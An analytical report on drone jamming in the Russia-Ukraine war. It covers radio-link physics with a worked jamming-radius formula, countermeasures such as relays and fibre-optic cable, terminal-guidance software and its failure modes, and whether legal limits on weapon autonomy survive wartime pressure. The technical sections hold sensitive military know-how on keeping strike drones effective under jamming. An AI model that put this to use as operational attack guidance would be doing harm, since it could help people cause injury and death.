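# Drone jamming, weapon autonomy and whether limits on weapons survive war

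## Jammed drones and limits on autonomy: the question and its terms

Weapon autonomy is the degree to which a weapon carries out an attack without a person directing it. It has become a daily practical matter in the war between Russia and Ukraine because both armies depend on small drones that pilots steer by radio, and both jam the radio. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that drones now fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on each side. Jamming is the most common form of electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment. One way round it is to let software on board the drone finish the attack that the pilot began.

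In a hypothetical but ordinary attack, a Ukrainian pilot in a cellar some kilometres behind the front flies an FPV (first-person view) drone towards a Russian truck. The drone is small and cheap, and the pilot steers it by watching its camera feed. About 300 metres from the truck, a jammer blocks the radio signal and the pilot's screen goes blank. Without guidance software, the drone falls or drifts off course and is lost. If it has such software and the pilot has already marked the truck on the screen, it flies the last 300 metres alone and hits the truck. If the pilot has not yet marked a target, the drone could instead search its own camera image for something that resembles a military vehicle and attack that.

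Would a promise to keep people in control of attacks survive a war in which keeping it meant losing most of one's drones? CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent without self-steering software and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Both groups have a stake in such figures. The figures support letting software steer a drone to a truck that a pilot has picked out, but they don't measure how much a force would gain by letting software choose the target.

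This report uses four terms to distinguish steering from choosing. The control link is the radio connection that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the drone's video back to the pilot. Target selection is the decision about which object or person to attack. Lock-on is the moment when a person or a program marks a target in the camera image and the software begins to follow it. Terminal guidance is the onboard software that then steers the drone through the last part of its flight. In the attack on the truck, the pilot or a commander first selected the truck, lock-on followed, and terminal guidance took over when the control link failed. Jamming in the last few hundred metres therefore interrupts only the steering, after a person has selected the target, while jamming that starts earlier in the flight interrupts both selection and steering.

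### A ladder of autonomy

Drones fall into four steps according to how much of the attack a person decides.

On the lowest step, remote piloting, a person flies the drone all the way to the target, usually as part of a small crew. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single FPV strike, including a pilot, an operator who watches sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

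At the next level of autonomy, a person marks a target and terminal guidance software steers the drone to it. The software controls the flight but does not choose the target. Still, if the tracker loses a truck behind a line of trees, it may pick up the next truck that comes into view, and the drone then hits something nobody chose.

On the third step, the crew marks an area instead of a target. It draws a boundary on a map, tells the software what kind of object to look for and sends the drone to search. The crew knows roughly where a strike may fall and on what sort of object, but not which vehicle the drone will hit or when. On the top step, the software chooses targets freely, with no boundary drawn by a person. The battery still limits how far the drone can fly, but no one has judged whether civilians live within that range.

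The earlier in the flight jamming breaks the link, the further up this ladder it pushes a force. According to CSIS, recognition software now works from about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and from as far as 2 kilometres in the best conditions. If the link fails within that range, the pilot has had a chance to mark a target, and terminal guidance is enough. If it fails 5 kilometres out, the pilot has not yet seen a target, so the attack can continue only if the software searches for one itself.

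### Where two definitions draw the line

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon for use in international talks. Ukraine has no legal definition. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any unmanned machine, or for one with some basic self-steering function, so a manufacturer's "autonomous drone" may only follow a target its pilot marked. Two definitions are precise enough to compare with the ladder.

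*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's standing directive on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The wording dates from 2012, except that the 2023 revision dropped "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The change made little difference because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

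The next category down is the semi-autonomous weapon, which the military intends to use only against individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The definition explicitly includes terminal guidance towards a selected target. The distinction depends on what makes a group specific. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a crew that sends a drone after any tank of one model inside a square on the map is using an autonomous weapon.

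The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition, based on what triggers the strike. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, sensor readings that match a general "target profile" set off the attack. The profile might be the shape or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. The user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, according to the ICRC's summary. On this view, locking on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC (2026) has kept the same basic test.

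| Step | The person decides | The software decides | Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Target and whole flight | Nothing about the attack | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Marked target | Target | Final approach | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Marked area | Area and kind of target | Which object, and when | Autonomous, unless an operator selected a specific group there | Autonomous |
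| Free choice | Launch | Where to search, which object, and when | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The US and ICRC definitions both distinguish a weapon sent at a marked target from one sent to search a marked area, but they disagree on borderline cases. Suppose scouts see a tank platoon enter a wood, and a crew sends a drone there to find and hit it. The US definition could class this drone as semi-autonomous, because that category includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, as long as tactics make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view. On a plain reading of the ICRC test, the drone is autonomous, because a match with a profile triggers the strike and nobody knows which tank it will hit. The two also differ on mines, which the ICRC treats as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and the US directive excludes from its scope.

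Under the US definition, a weapon that its operator can watch and override still counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input. Writers often call this arrangement "human on the loop", whereas a human "in the loop" must approve each attack. A July 2026 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and warns that people use such terms interchangeably. If jamming cuts the control link, a drone that needs fresh approval for its attack has to break off, while one that only allows a veto carries on and its operator can no longer veto the attack.

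The Department of Defense's 2012 directive addressed this case directly. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence. Its nearest equivalent is a more general rule that a weapon unable to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from its operator. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days. No new text appears to have come out by early December.

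### Why outsiders cannot check

The Congressional Research Service explains that the US categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is. This is a sensible basis for a commander writing orders but a poor one for a rival government checking whether the other side is keeping to a limit, because the operator's role leaves very little trace in the hardware.

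Ukrainian firms sell self-steering as a module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that typically consists of a chip with software and sometimes a camera. CSIS reports that firms design these modules to fit many machines, from FPV drones to long-range drones and gun turrets. Suppose one runs recognition software that outlines every vehicle in the picture. In one mode, the program waits for the pilot to pick an outline. In another, it selects the outline with the highest score and proceeds without waiting. The airframe, camera and chip are the same in both modes, so a setting may be the only difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one.

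Crews and developers can also change that setting after any inspection. Ukrainian developers favour small recognition models because they can retrain and update them quickly as the battlefield changes. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, Department of Defense officials must verify that its engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sound safety rule, but it also makes an inspection a weak guide to what the same drone will do months later.

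Captured drones provide limited evidence of whether a person or a program chose the target. A drone that reaches its target usually destroys itself, and Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software to stop Russian engineers from copying it, which also stops inspectors from reading it. Footage does little to settle the question either, since a drone striking a truck looks much the same whether a pilot or a program picked the truck. The Turkish outlet Anews observed in a report on the diplomatic talks that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

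Some breaches would be detectable. A drone with neither a radio receiver nor a cable back to its pilot cannot have consulted anyone after launch, although it may have been flying to coordinates that a person chose. Investigators who recover an intact drone with readable memory could learn a good deal. But a government that wanted to hide what its drones do would leave the radio in. A ceiling on autonomy, at least one drawn between the marked target and the marked area, is therefore an unverifiable limit, meaning that other states cannot reliably detect a breach by inspection or observation. This conclusion is inferred from how the drones work, and a treaty with intrusive access to software might weaken it, though armies at war with each other are unlikely to grant that access.

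### Military necessity in law and in ordinary speech

Officials who want to cross such a limit in wartime will probably plead military necessity. In the laws of war, military necessity permits a force to do what it needs to do to defeat the enemy, so long as the law does not forbid it. It justifies an exception to a rule only where the rule itself provides for one. The ICRC states that parties to a conflict must respect the law "in all circumstances", so an army may not use a forbidden weapon even if it will lose without it.

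In ordinary speech, military necessity means "we need this to win", a claim about the battlefield that can be true of an unlawful weapon. American policy allows for need in this looser sense. Most new autonomous weapons require approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review "in cases of urgent military need". The Department of Defense can allow this because the review is its own procedure. The waiver does not cover the obligation to use such weapons in accordance with the law of war, which is set out in a separate paragraph.

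The two meanings are hard to separate where the law is unsettled. The ICRC holds that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons and constrains the rest, but it concedes that states differ over what the existing rules require. No treaty sets a limit at any point on the ladder. States discuss the subject under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they decide by consensus, and in November 2026 its parties agreed only to continue their work for two more years. A commander whose drones search a marked area for tanks, far from any civilians, can therefore argue that he needs the drones and that nothing forbids them. If his government has promised to keep a person in control of every attack, that promise is a policy the government can withdraw without breaking any treaty.

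## How jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, and how pilots keep control

A small drone may depend on three kinds of radio signal. Two of them, the pilot's commands and the camera picture sent back, make up the control link. The third comes from navigation satellites such as GPS, and the drone uses it to work out its position. Jamming means transmitting so much noise on a signal's frequency that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal.

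Satellite navigation is the easiest of these to jam, because its signal comes from satellites some 20,000 kilometres up and is very faint when it arrives. The loss matters little for FPV drones. Paul Schwennesen's *Ukraine’s DIY drones defy Russian jamming*, an account of a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, reports that crews expect to have no satellite navigation over the battlefield. Many short-range FPVs carry no receiver for it, and their pilots navigate by their knowledge of the landscape. Larger drones that fly further combine several imperfect substitutes, such as antennas that filter out jamming and ground radio beacons, whose position error typically grows to tens of metres beyond about 10 kilometres.

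Losing the control link is far more serious. The pilot may lose the command signal and watch the drone fly on without being able to steer it, or lose the video and have to steer blind. The command signal carries very little data, so engineers can protect it more easily. Live video needs a wide channel, and jammer crews can easily find and overpower the analogue video that most FPV drones use. Schwennesen found Ukrainian command links remarkably resistant to Russian jamming, while video remained a weak point for both armies. One engineer told him that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot by filling the screen with static, not to take over the drone.

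### Why the last stretch is the hardest

As a drone approaches a truck, it flies away from its pilot and towards any jammer protecting the truck, so its pilot's signal gets weaker while the jammer's noise gets stronger. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, quotes the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, as listing short-range jammers among the protections that Russian vehicles and fighting positions now carry everywhere.

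A drone can also lose its signal without any jamming when it descends to hit a target. Suppose the pilot's antenna is on a 5-metre mast, the target truck is 5 kilometres away, and there is a line of trees 15 metres high half a kilometre short of the truck. A straight line from the antenna over the treetops passes about 16 metres above the truck. Once the drone sinks below that height, the trees block the line, and the signal weakens or drops out in the last seconds of the dive. If the drone flies into a building or cellar, the signal is usually lost at once.

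A drone may also have to cross a jammed area before it gets near its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who complained in summer 2024 that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to keep contact with a drone from the moment of launch.

### The jamming radius

How close a drone can get before its commands fail follows from one fact about radio. In open space the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. The pilot's signal therefore reaches the drone at a strength proportional to the pilot's power divided by the square of the pilot's distance, and the jamming follows the same rule from the jammer's position. The link breaks when the jamming is M times stronger than the signal. The better the engineers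 have protected the link, the higher M is. Solving for the jammer's distance at that point gives the textbook relation:

jamming radius = pilot distance × √(jammer power ÷ (pilot power × M))

If a pilot 5 kilometres from the drone transmits 1 watt, a jammer transmits 10 watts and M is 100, the fraction under the root is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. Its square root is about 0.32, so the jamming radius is about 1.6 kilometres. If M is 1,000, the radius is 500 metres. If the link fails as soon as jamming matches the signal, M is 1 and the radius is nearly 16 kilometres, so the pilot would lose the drone soon after take-off.

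Recognition software works in combat at about 1 kilometre, a distance between these two radii. With the better-protected link, the pilot can mark the truck at that distance and still have half a kilometre of working connection left. With the weaker link, the connection fails about 600 metres before the drone gets that close, and unless the crew can restore it, they must give up the attack or leave the choice of target to the software.

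The same relation shows how much each change in the situation affects the radius. The figures below are calculated from the 5-kilometre case, not measured.

| Situation | Radius if M is 100 | Radius if M is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot 5 km away, 1 W against 10 W | 1.6 km | 500 m |
| Pilot moves back to 10 km | 3.2 km | 1 km |
| Jammer spreads its 10 W evenly over ten frequency bands | 500 m | 160 m |
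| Antenna concentrates the pilot's signal tenfold towards the drone | 500 m | 160 m |
| Relay transmits 1 W from 2 km away | 630 m | 200 m |
| Signals fall with the fourth power of distance | 2.8 km | 1.6 km |

The last row concerns the formula's largest simplification, which is to assume that signals travel through free space. Radio waves that travel low over flat ground are partly cancelled by their own reflections, and in the standard model of this effect, received power falls with the fourth power of distance once the path is long enough. That weakens the pilot's signal more than the jammer's, because the pilot's path is longer, so the free-space radius is often too small. Hills and trees make this worse. But the formula also assumes that the jammer transmits on exactly the right frequency, and it often doesn't. The formula uses the distance between pilot and drone at the moment the link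 breaks. If the 5 kilometres instead separate the pilot from the jammer, and the drone flies straight from one towards the other, the radius shrinks slightly, to about 1.2 kilometres or 450 metres.

The relation describes only the commands, which the drone receives. The pilot's ground station receives the video, so a jammer has to overpower the video signal there. When the drone is very close to the jammer, both are about equally far from the pilot, so only their transmitting power and the video link's resistance to jamming matter. A jammer can therefore cut off a pilot's video from many kilometres away. Schwennesen describes Russian jammers that scan broad ranges of frequencies from high ground well behind the front.

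### How many drones fail, and how much of that is jamming

The best-known estimate of Ukrainian drone losses is about 10,000 a month, from RUSI's May 2023 report *Meatgrinder*. The figure comes from interviews with Ukrainian officers and specialists and an officer from one of Ukraine's partners. It covers all kinds of drones, including reconnaissance quadcopters that crews meant to recover. RUSI named Russian interference with satellite navigation as one contributor but did not say how much of the total it caused. At the time, Russia had about one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, and Ukrainian officers believed that nearly every Russian line platoon also had some counter-drone device.

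The number of drones lost is a less useful measure of jamming now that most are meant to be destroyed in use. Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, puts Ukrainian use at more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. The share of FPV drones that never reach their target is more useful. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025 and covering 2024, put it at 60 to 80 per cent, depending on the stretch of front and the pilot's skill. At those rates, a crew needs between two and a half and five drones on average for each one that arrives. RUSI's range means that 20 to 40 per cent arrive, compared with the CSIS figure of 10 to 20 per cent of radio drones succeeding, though CSIS may have counted success more strictly than arrival.

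A Russian counter-drone unit claimed a higher rate, telling the newspaper Izvestia that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs near Bakhmut failed to arrive, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit had reason to praise its own work, and the article adds that distance and terrain also blocked the drones' link to their pilots.

Later evidence is thinner. In 2025 Max Makarchuk, who heads artificial intelligence at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing. He gave no number, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* makes clear that his job is to promote the software that would replace the pilot's link. The nearest RUSI estimate for 2026, reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets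 After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, is that around 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets. Those drones have to get past missiles and guns deep inside Russia, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often FPVs hit their targets at the front.

These numbers don't distinguish jamming from the other reasons FPV attacks fail, such as drones being shot down, nets, bad weather and pilot error. RUSI's range therefore gives only an upper limit for 2024. Jamming stopped at most 60 to 80% of drones, and the true share was lower by an unknown amount.

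The experience of Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commands an electronic warfare company in Ukraine's 56th brigade, gives a rough idea of what jamming does on its own. Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* summarises his written account. Near Donetsk in late 2022, his unit met hardly any jamming, and one of its commercial quadcopters flew for six months. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole, where it lost or had to ground three quadcopters within two weeks, and a larger drone crashed after jamming. The unit flew the same types of drone in both places, which makes the comparison better than most, but it covers one brigade and very few drones, at a time before FPV drones dominated the front. Flying radio and cable-guided drones from the same unit against the same targets would isolate the effect of jamming much better.

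### Frequencies, antennas and relays

Crews respond first by moving to a frequency that the enemy is not jamming. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used two bands, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy reports, they were spread from 300–400 to 1,200 megahertz, and the front had too few jammers, of too few types, to cover that whole range.

Shutyi says his brigade mounted jammers on its pickups early in 2024, and drivers told him of Russian drones dropping out of the air in front of them. By spring one standard module was no longer enough, and a vehicle needed four or five by summer and seven by autumn. Seven 50-watt modules total 350 watts, more than a pickup's generator could sustain without extra batteries, and infantry could barely carry the kit. In terms of the formula, the pilots had forced the jammer to divide its power without transmitting any louder themselves.

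Digital links add another kind of protection by hopping between frequencies many times a second. They also keep the enemy from watching the video, whereas anyone with a portable receiver tuned to the right frequency can watch an analogue feed. One of Molloy's interviewees described soldiers doing this to work out which target a drone was heading for. Analogue video still dominates at the front because it is cheap and fast. Schwennesen gives its delay as about 20 milliseconds, against 100 for digital. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone travels a third of a metre during the analogue delay and more than a metre and a half during the digital one, which is enough to miss the open hatch of an armoured vehicle. The need for low delay therefore limits how much protection the video link can have.

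A directional antenna sends more of the pilot's signal power towards the drone and picks up less noise from other directions. A Ukrainian soldier told Molloy that with modified antennas and signal boosters his team could fly a commercial quadcopter 15 kilometres out and back "if we are lucky" and no one is jamming, compared with 3 kilometres as sold. But when the jammer is near the target, the pilot's antenna points at both and cannot shut out the jammer's noise, because it comes from the same direction as the drone's video.

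The third option is to bring the transmitter closer. Pilots cannot easily do this, because they have to sit still while they fly and the enemy hunts them. Jack Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes Russian forces systematically locating and striking Ukrainian pilots, which has pushed crews further from the front. He says this is why most FPV kills happen within 3 kilometres either side of Ukraine's forward positions, according to Ukrainian military statistics from 2025. In the formula, doubling the pilot's distance from the drone doubles the jamming radius, so an enemy that can't jam a drone well can still weaken its link by threatening the pilot.

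A relay drone hovers at height and passes on the pilot's commands, which puts an antenna forward without putting a person there. In the earlier example, a relay 2 kilometres from the truck and 100 metres up would have a clear line of sight over the trees to the ground where the truck stands, so the attacking drone would keep its link all the way down if no one were jamming. With the 10-watt jammer at the truck, the relay cuts the jamming radius from 1.6 kilometres to about 630 metres. The relay can't come within about a kilometre of the jammer without losing its own link to the pilot. Bomber drones also set relays down on the ground, and Russian crews have used a fixed-wing drone to carry a small FPV towards its target before releasing it.

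Some drones are controlled over existing mobile or satellite networks. Molloy reports that a growing number carry SIM cards for Ukrainian mobile networks, so that operators can steer or correct them over the mobile internet. Schwennesen found Ukrainian engineers building longer-range control chains on the same principle. In Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, almost impossible to jam. Russian forces had recently lost nearly all access to it. Even when jammers can't break such a link, the company that runs it can cut off a user.

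### Fibre-optic cable

Pilots can avoid radio jamming entirely by flying a drone connected by fibre-optic cable. The drone carries a reel of glass fibre, about as thin as a hair, that unwinds behind it in flight. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so there is no radio link to jam and no transmission from the drone for the enemy to detect. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, even behind trees, in stairwells and underground, and can turn away if the target proves to be the wrong one.

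Armies have used wire-guided missiles for decades. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company built a fibre drone in 2022, but paid 1,000 dollars for 500 metres of cable, which made the drone too expensive to use as a mass weapon. Russia fielded fibre drones first. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, documented a Russian fibre-optic FPV on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian developers copied the approach within about a week. But Russia scaled up faster, and during its winter operations in Kursk in early 2025 its fibre drones overwhelmed Ukrainian supply routes. Shutyi, whose job was to stop drones by jamming, wrote that there was nothing to counter them with.

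The range of fibre drones has grown quickly. According to Molloy, those on both sides typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026. There were later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres, and of Russian attempts to reach 65.

Longer fibre adds weight. Ordinary coated telecom fibre weighs roughly 70 grams a kilometre, so 20 kilometres weighs about 1.4 kilograms and 50 kilometres about 3.5, not counting the reel. The most common FPV drones carry a charge of up to 1.5 kilograms, according to a soldier's account in War on the Rocks. Thinner fibre saves some weight, but a long-range fibre drone still needs a bigger airframe or a smaller warhead. Engineers try to make up for some of this by using the reel's hollow core. According to Ukrainian technicians Schwennesen met, Russians pack explosive into it, while Ukrainians are trying to fit electronics there.

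The cable causes other problems. It catches on branches, so Russian pilots had to fly slowly in the woods of Kursk, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, so much spent fibre lay on the ground that it wound into vehicles' running gear and stopped them. Watling notes that the enemy can also find and strike pilots who use fibre.

The cable cost 2,000 dollars a kilometre in 2022. Once factories scaled up, a 50-kilometre spool cost around 300 dollars, or 6 dollars a kilometre. By May 2026 the same spool cost about 2,500 dollars, the Kyiv Independent reported, while a radio-controlled FPV drone could cost as little as 350. Both armies import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers.

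These prices give a rough test of when cable is worth buying, assuming that a fibre drone costs the same as a radio drone plus its spool and counting only money. At the old price, a fibre drone cost 650 dollars and broke even if it arrived nearly twice as often as a radio drone. At the new price, it costs 2,850 dollars and would have to arrive eight times as often, which is impossible if even one radio drone in five gets through. Few attacks need 50 kilometres of fibre, though. If the price scales with length, 20 kilometres costs about 1,000 dollars, and the drone has to arrive about four times as often. If 20 per cent of radio drones get through, 77 per cent of fibre drones would have to arrive to break even, which is demanding but conceivable. Where jamming stops every radio drone, cable is worth buying at any price a force can afford.

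Fibre drones' share of the total is harder to estimate. Schwennesen called them a "substantial and growing subset" in early 2026 but gave no number. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia has invested heavily in them and that Ukraine relies on them far less, which left Russian units more exposed when the price of cable rose. Shutyi predicted in 2025 that Russia would eventually replace hand-flown radio FPVs with standard fibre models, but the price of cable has since made that much more expensive.

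### Why pilots chose the cable over the software

Fibre-optic drones spread partly because machine vision, the image recognition on which terminal guidance relies, was not ready. Russia and Ukraine were both working on it by mid-2023, but the Institute for the Study of War found that they ran into difficulties in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to scaling up fibre-optic drones instead. Russian developers had worked on both technologies at once, probably to avoid waiting for the software to mature. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw", and a Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on fibre.

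Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who used to chair Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than software targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. He works in the field he is criticising, so his view is more persuasive than a cable maker's would be. In August 2025, an officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling much the same, saying that if his pilots could keep the video feed, they would use automatic lock-on only against a few kinds of target.

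These people kept a person in control because a person hit more targets, and none of them argued from law or ethics. As long as that is true, a rule requiring human control does not make an army less effective while the link holds. But the evidence does not assure us that the army would keep a person in control once software became the better pilot or cable became too expensive.

A force can also avoid jamming by using a weapon that needs no control link. Watling describes howitzers firing laser-guided shells, which jamming does not affect and which carry enough explosive to break into dug-in positions that small drones can barely damage. A person still picks the target, and a drone often marks it with the laser. That drone's radio link needs protecting, but the drone can keep its distance instead of diving at the jammer. Unguided artillery also works in heavy jamming, though less precisely.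 Senior drone officers Watling interviewed said that Ukraine used FPVs very inefficiently because it lacked other means. Some of the pressure towards autonomy in this war therefore comes from a shortage of shells, and a better-supplied army would feel less of it.

### Jamming closes areas, not the fleet

Schwennesen concluded in 2026 that interference with the control link "has not broken Ukraine's small-drone ecosystem". His evidence comes from engineers who build the countermeasures and are unlikely to call them a failure. But figures on production and use support his conclusion. Ukrainian firms made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, by Molloy's count, and an army would not use 200,000 drones a month if jamming had made them useless. One response to jamming has been to send more drones. Ukrainian technicians described the Russian approach as sending another ten to finish the job.

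Watling's more limited claim, that electronic warfare can deny part of the battlefield to radio-controlled FPVs, is compatible with this. Jamming blocks them in particular places at particular times, especially around vehicles, headquarters and attacking troops, which are also what a force most wants to hit. It also affects the side that uses it. When Ukrainian units assault a position, they jam aggressively to protect their infantry, which makes their own FPVs hard to use, so they rely more on artillery during the assault. Even the jammers on a single platoon's vehicles can cut the platoon's own radios unless someone coordinates them.

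Pilots can also regain access to a jammed area by destroying the jammer. One of Molloy's interviewees said that his unit often sent a single drone to find and destroy the jamming station before the rest followed. An investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, told the Kyiv Independent that it had tracked nearly 80 Ukrainian attacks on Russian air defence and electronic warfare systems in March and April 2026, a 300 per cent increase. Destroying a jammer restores the range of radio-controlled drones for as long as the gap in jamming lasts.

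Each of these remedies adds a cost to every flight or needs constant renewal, which matters once software becomes a real alternative. Makarchuk, the Brave1 official, estimated in 2025 that fitting a drone with simple targeting software cost about 150 dollars. That was half the price of a 50-kilometre spool of cable when cable was cheap, and about a seventeenth of the price in May 2026.

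## Terminal guidance: the drone finishes an attack that a person chose

Cable, relays and better antennas protect the control link, while terminal guidance makes losing that link matter less. Ukrainian soldiers call terminal guidance last-mile navigation, according to CSIS.

### From the pilot's mark to the impact

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, showed CSIS what a pilot sees during this sequence. The picture was ordinary, blurry analogue video with one section enlarged. When a moving truck appeared in that section, the pilot flipped one switch, the software drew a red square round the truck, and the drone began to steer itself. One program then followed the truck while another flew the drone. A neural network, a program that learns from example images, kept correcting the outline of the truck as it moved.

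Following an object from one picture to the next takes much less computing than recognising it. At 30 pictures a second, a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour moves just over half a metre between pictures, so the software only has to search a small patch around the truck's last position for the closest match. The simplest trackers have no information about what the object is and follow any object in the same way. The software measures how far the object is from where it should be in the picture, turns that distance into a steering correction, and repeats the cycle until impact.

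If the control link survives, the pilot can still intervene. Drone manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, and its pilots can nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank during the dive. If the link fails, the drone continues its attack and nobody can correct or cancel it. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a civilian car draws level with the truck in those seconds, a pilot who has lost a radio link can't turn the drone away, whereas one using a fibre-optic cable could.

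Some modules also help the pilot find the target. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* relays a statement by the drone maker TAF Industries about software that draws a rectangle round every possible target in view. The drone homes in only after the operator confirms the attack. ZIR, another Ukrainian module, recognises tanks, artillery, infantry, and civilian cars and minivans, according to CSIS. A person still chooses the target in these systems, but from candidates the software proposes. TAF presents this as a benefit because pilots might otherwise miss some targets, but it could also lead a tired pilot to accept a rectangle without looking hard at what is inside it.

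Jamming is only one reason why the link drops. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, says that Ukrainian operators often lose the signal before impact, partly because of the drones' design. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian report on his interview with Business Insider, gives the example of the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone that communicates with its operator through an onboard Starlink terminal. A steep dive or a hard turn can make the antenna lose the satellite. An army would therefore want terminal guidance for such a drone even if the enemy had no jammers.

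If a pilot loses the link before seeing a target, VGI-9 offers a partial remedy similar to a car's cruise control. The drone holds its height, speed and direction while it crosses the jammed area, then the pilot takes back control on the far side and looks for a target. This works only where the jamming stops short of the target. CSIS found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot who marks the target from 500 metres still has a working link. Deep inside the area of a larger jammer, the pilot may never get a picture clear enough to mark a target.

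### Where the lock fails

Terminal guidance is limited by how large the target appears in the camera's picture. Suppose an analogue camera has a 120-degree field of view and a picture 720 pixels across. At 500 metres, the picture covers a width of about 1.7 kilometres, and a 7-metre truck seen from the side fills about 3 pixels. At 100 metres it fills about 15. A standing person at 500 metres is less than one pixel high. The camera is invented, but these results are consistent with a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement to a reporter in May 2025, relayed by the Institute for the Study of War, that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The 1 kilometre that CSIS reports could reflect a sharper camera with a narrower view, or optimism among the people it interviewed.

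The same manufacturer said that his drones had trouble homing in on moving targets. CSIS explains that the difficulty depends on the angle of approach. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour approaches from behind a truck that is doing 40, it closes at 60 kilometres an hour and has 30 seconds to correct its course over the last 500 metres. Head-on, the two close at 140 kilometres an hour and the drone has 13 seconds. If the truck is crossing its path, the drone has to keep turning towards a point ahead of the truck. Manufacturers claim that ZIR works against vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour and VGI-9 against vehicles moving at up to 80.

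Software has its clearest advantage over a pilot when the target is moving, because the camera and computer are both on the drone and the video doesn't have to be transmitted. CSIS lists delays of two to three seconds among the problems that pilots face. A truck doing 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres in that time. Schwennesen gives only 20 to 100 milliseconds for sending the video, so the CSIS figure probably describes very poor connections.

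Smoke, fog, snow and darkness can hide the target from the camera, and infrared cameras also work less well in bad conditions. If the tracker loses the target for a second, the drone can keep flying towards the predicted position and search again there, but it may then follow the wrong vehicle.

A lock can also drift off a target that is in plain view. A truck looks different as the drone gets closer, so the software has to keep updating its stored image of the truck. If a little of the background gets into that image, the next match includes more of the background, and after enough updates the software may be following the background itself. Combat footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War links the footage to wider reports of faults in the Lancet's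 lock-on mode. The video doesn't show what caused the swerve, but this kind of drift would produce such a miss.

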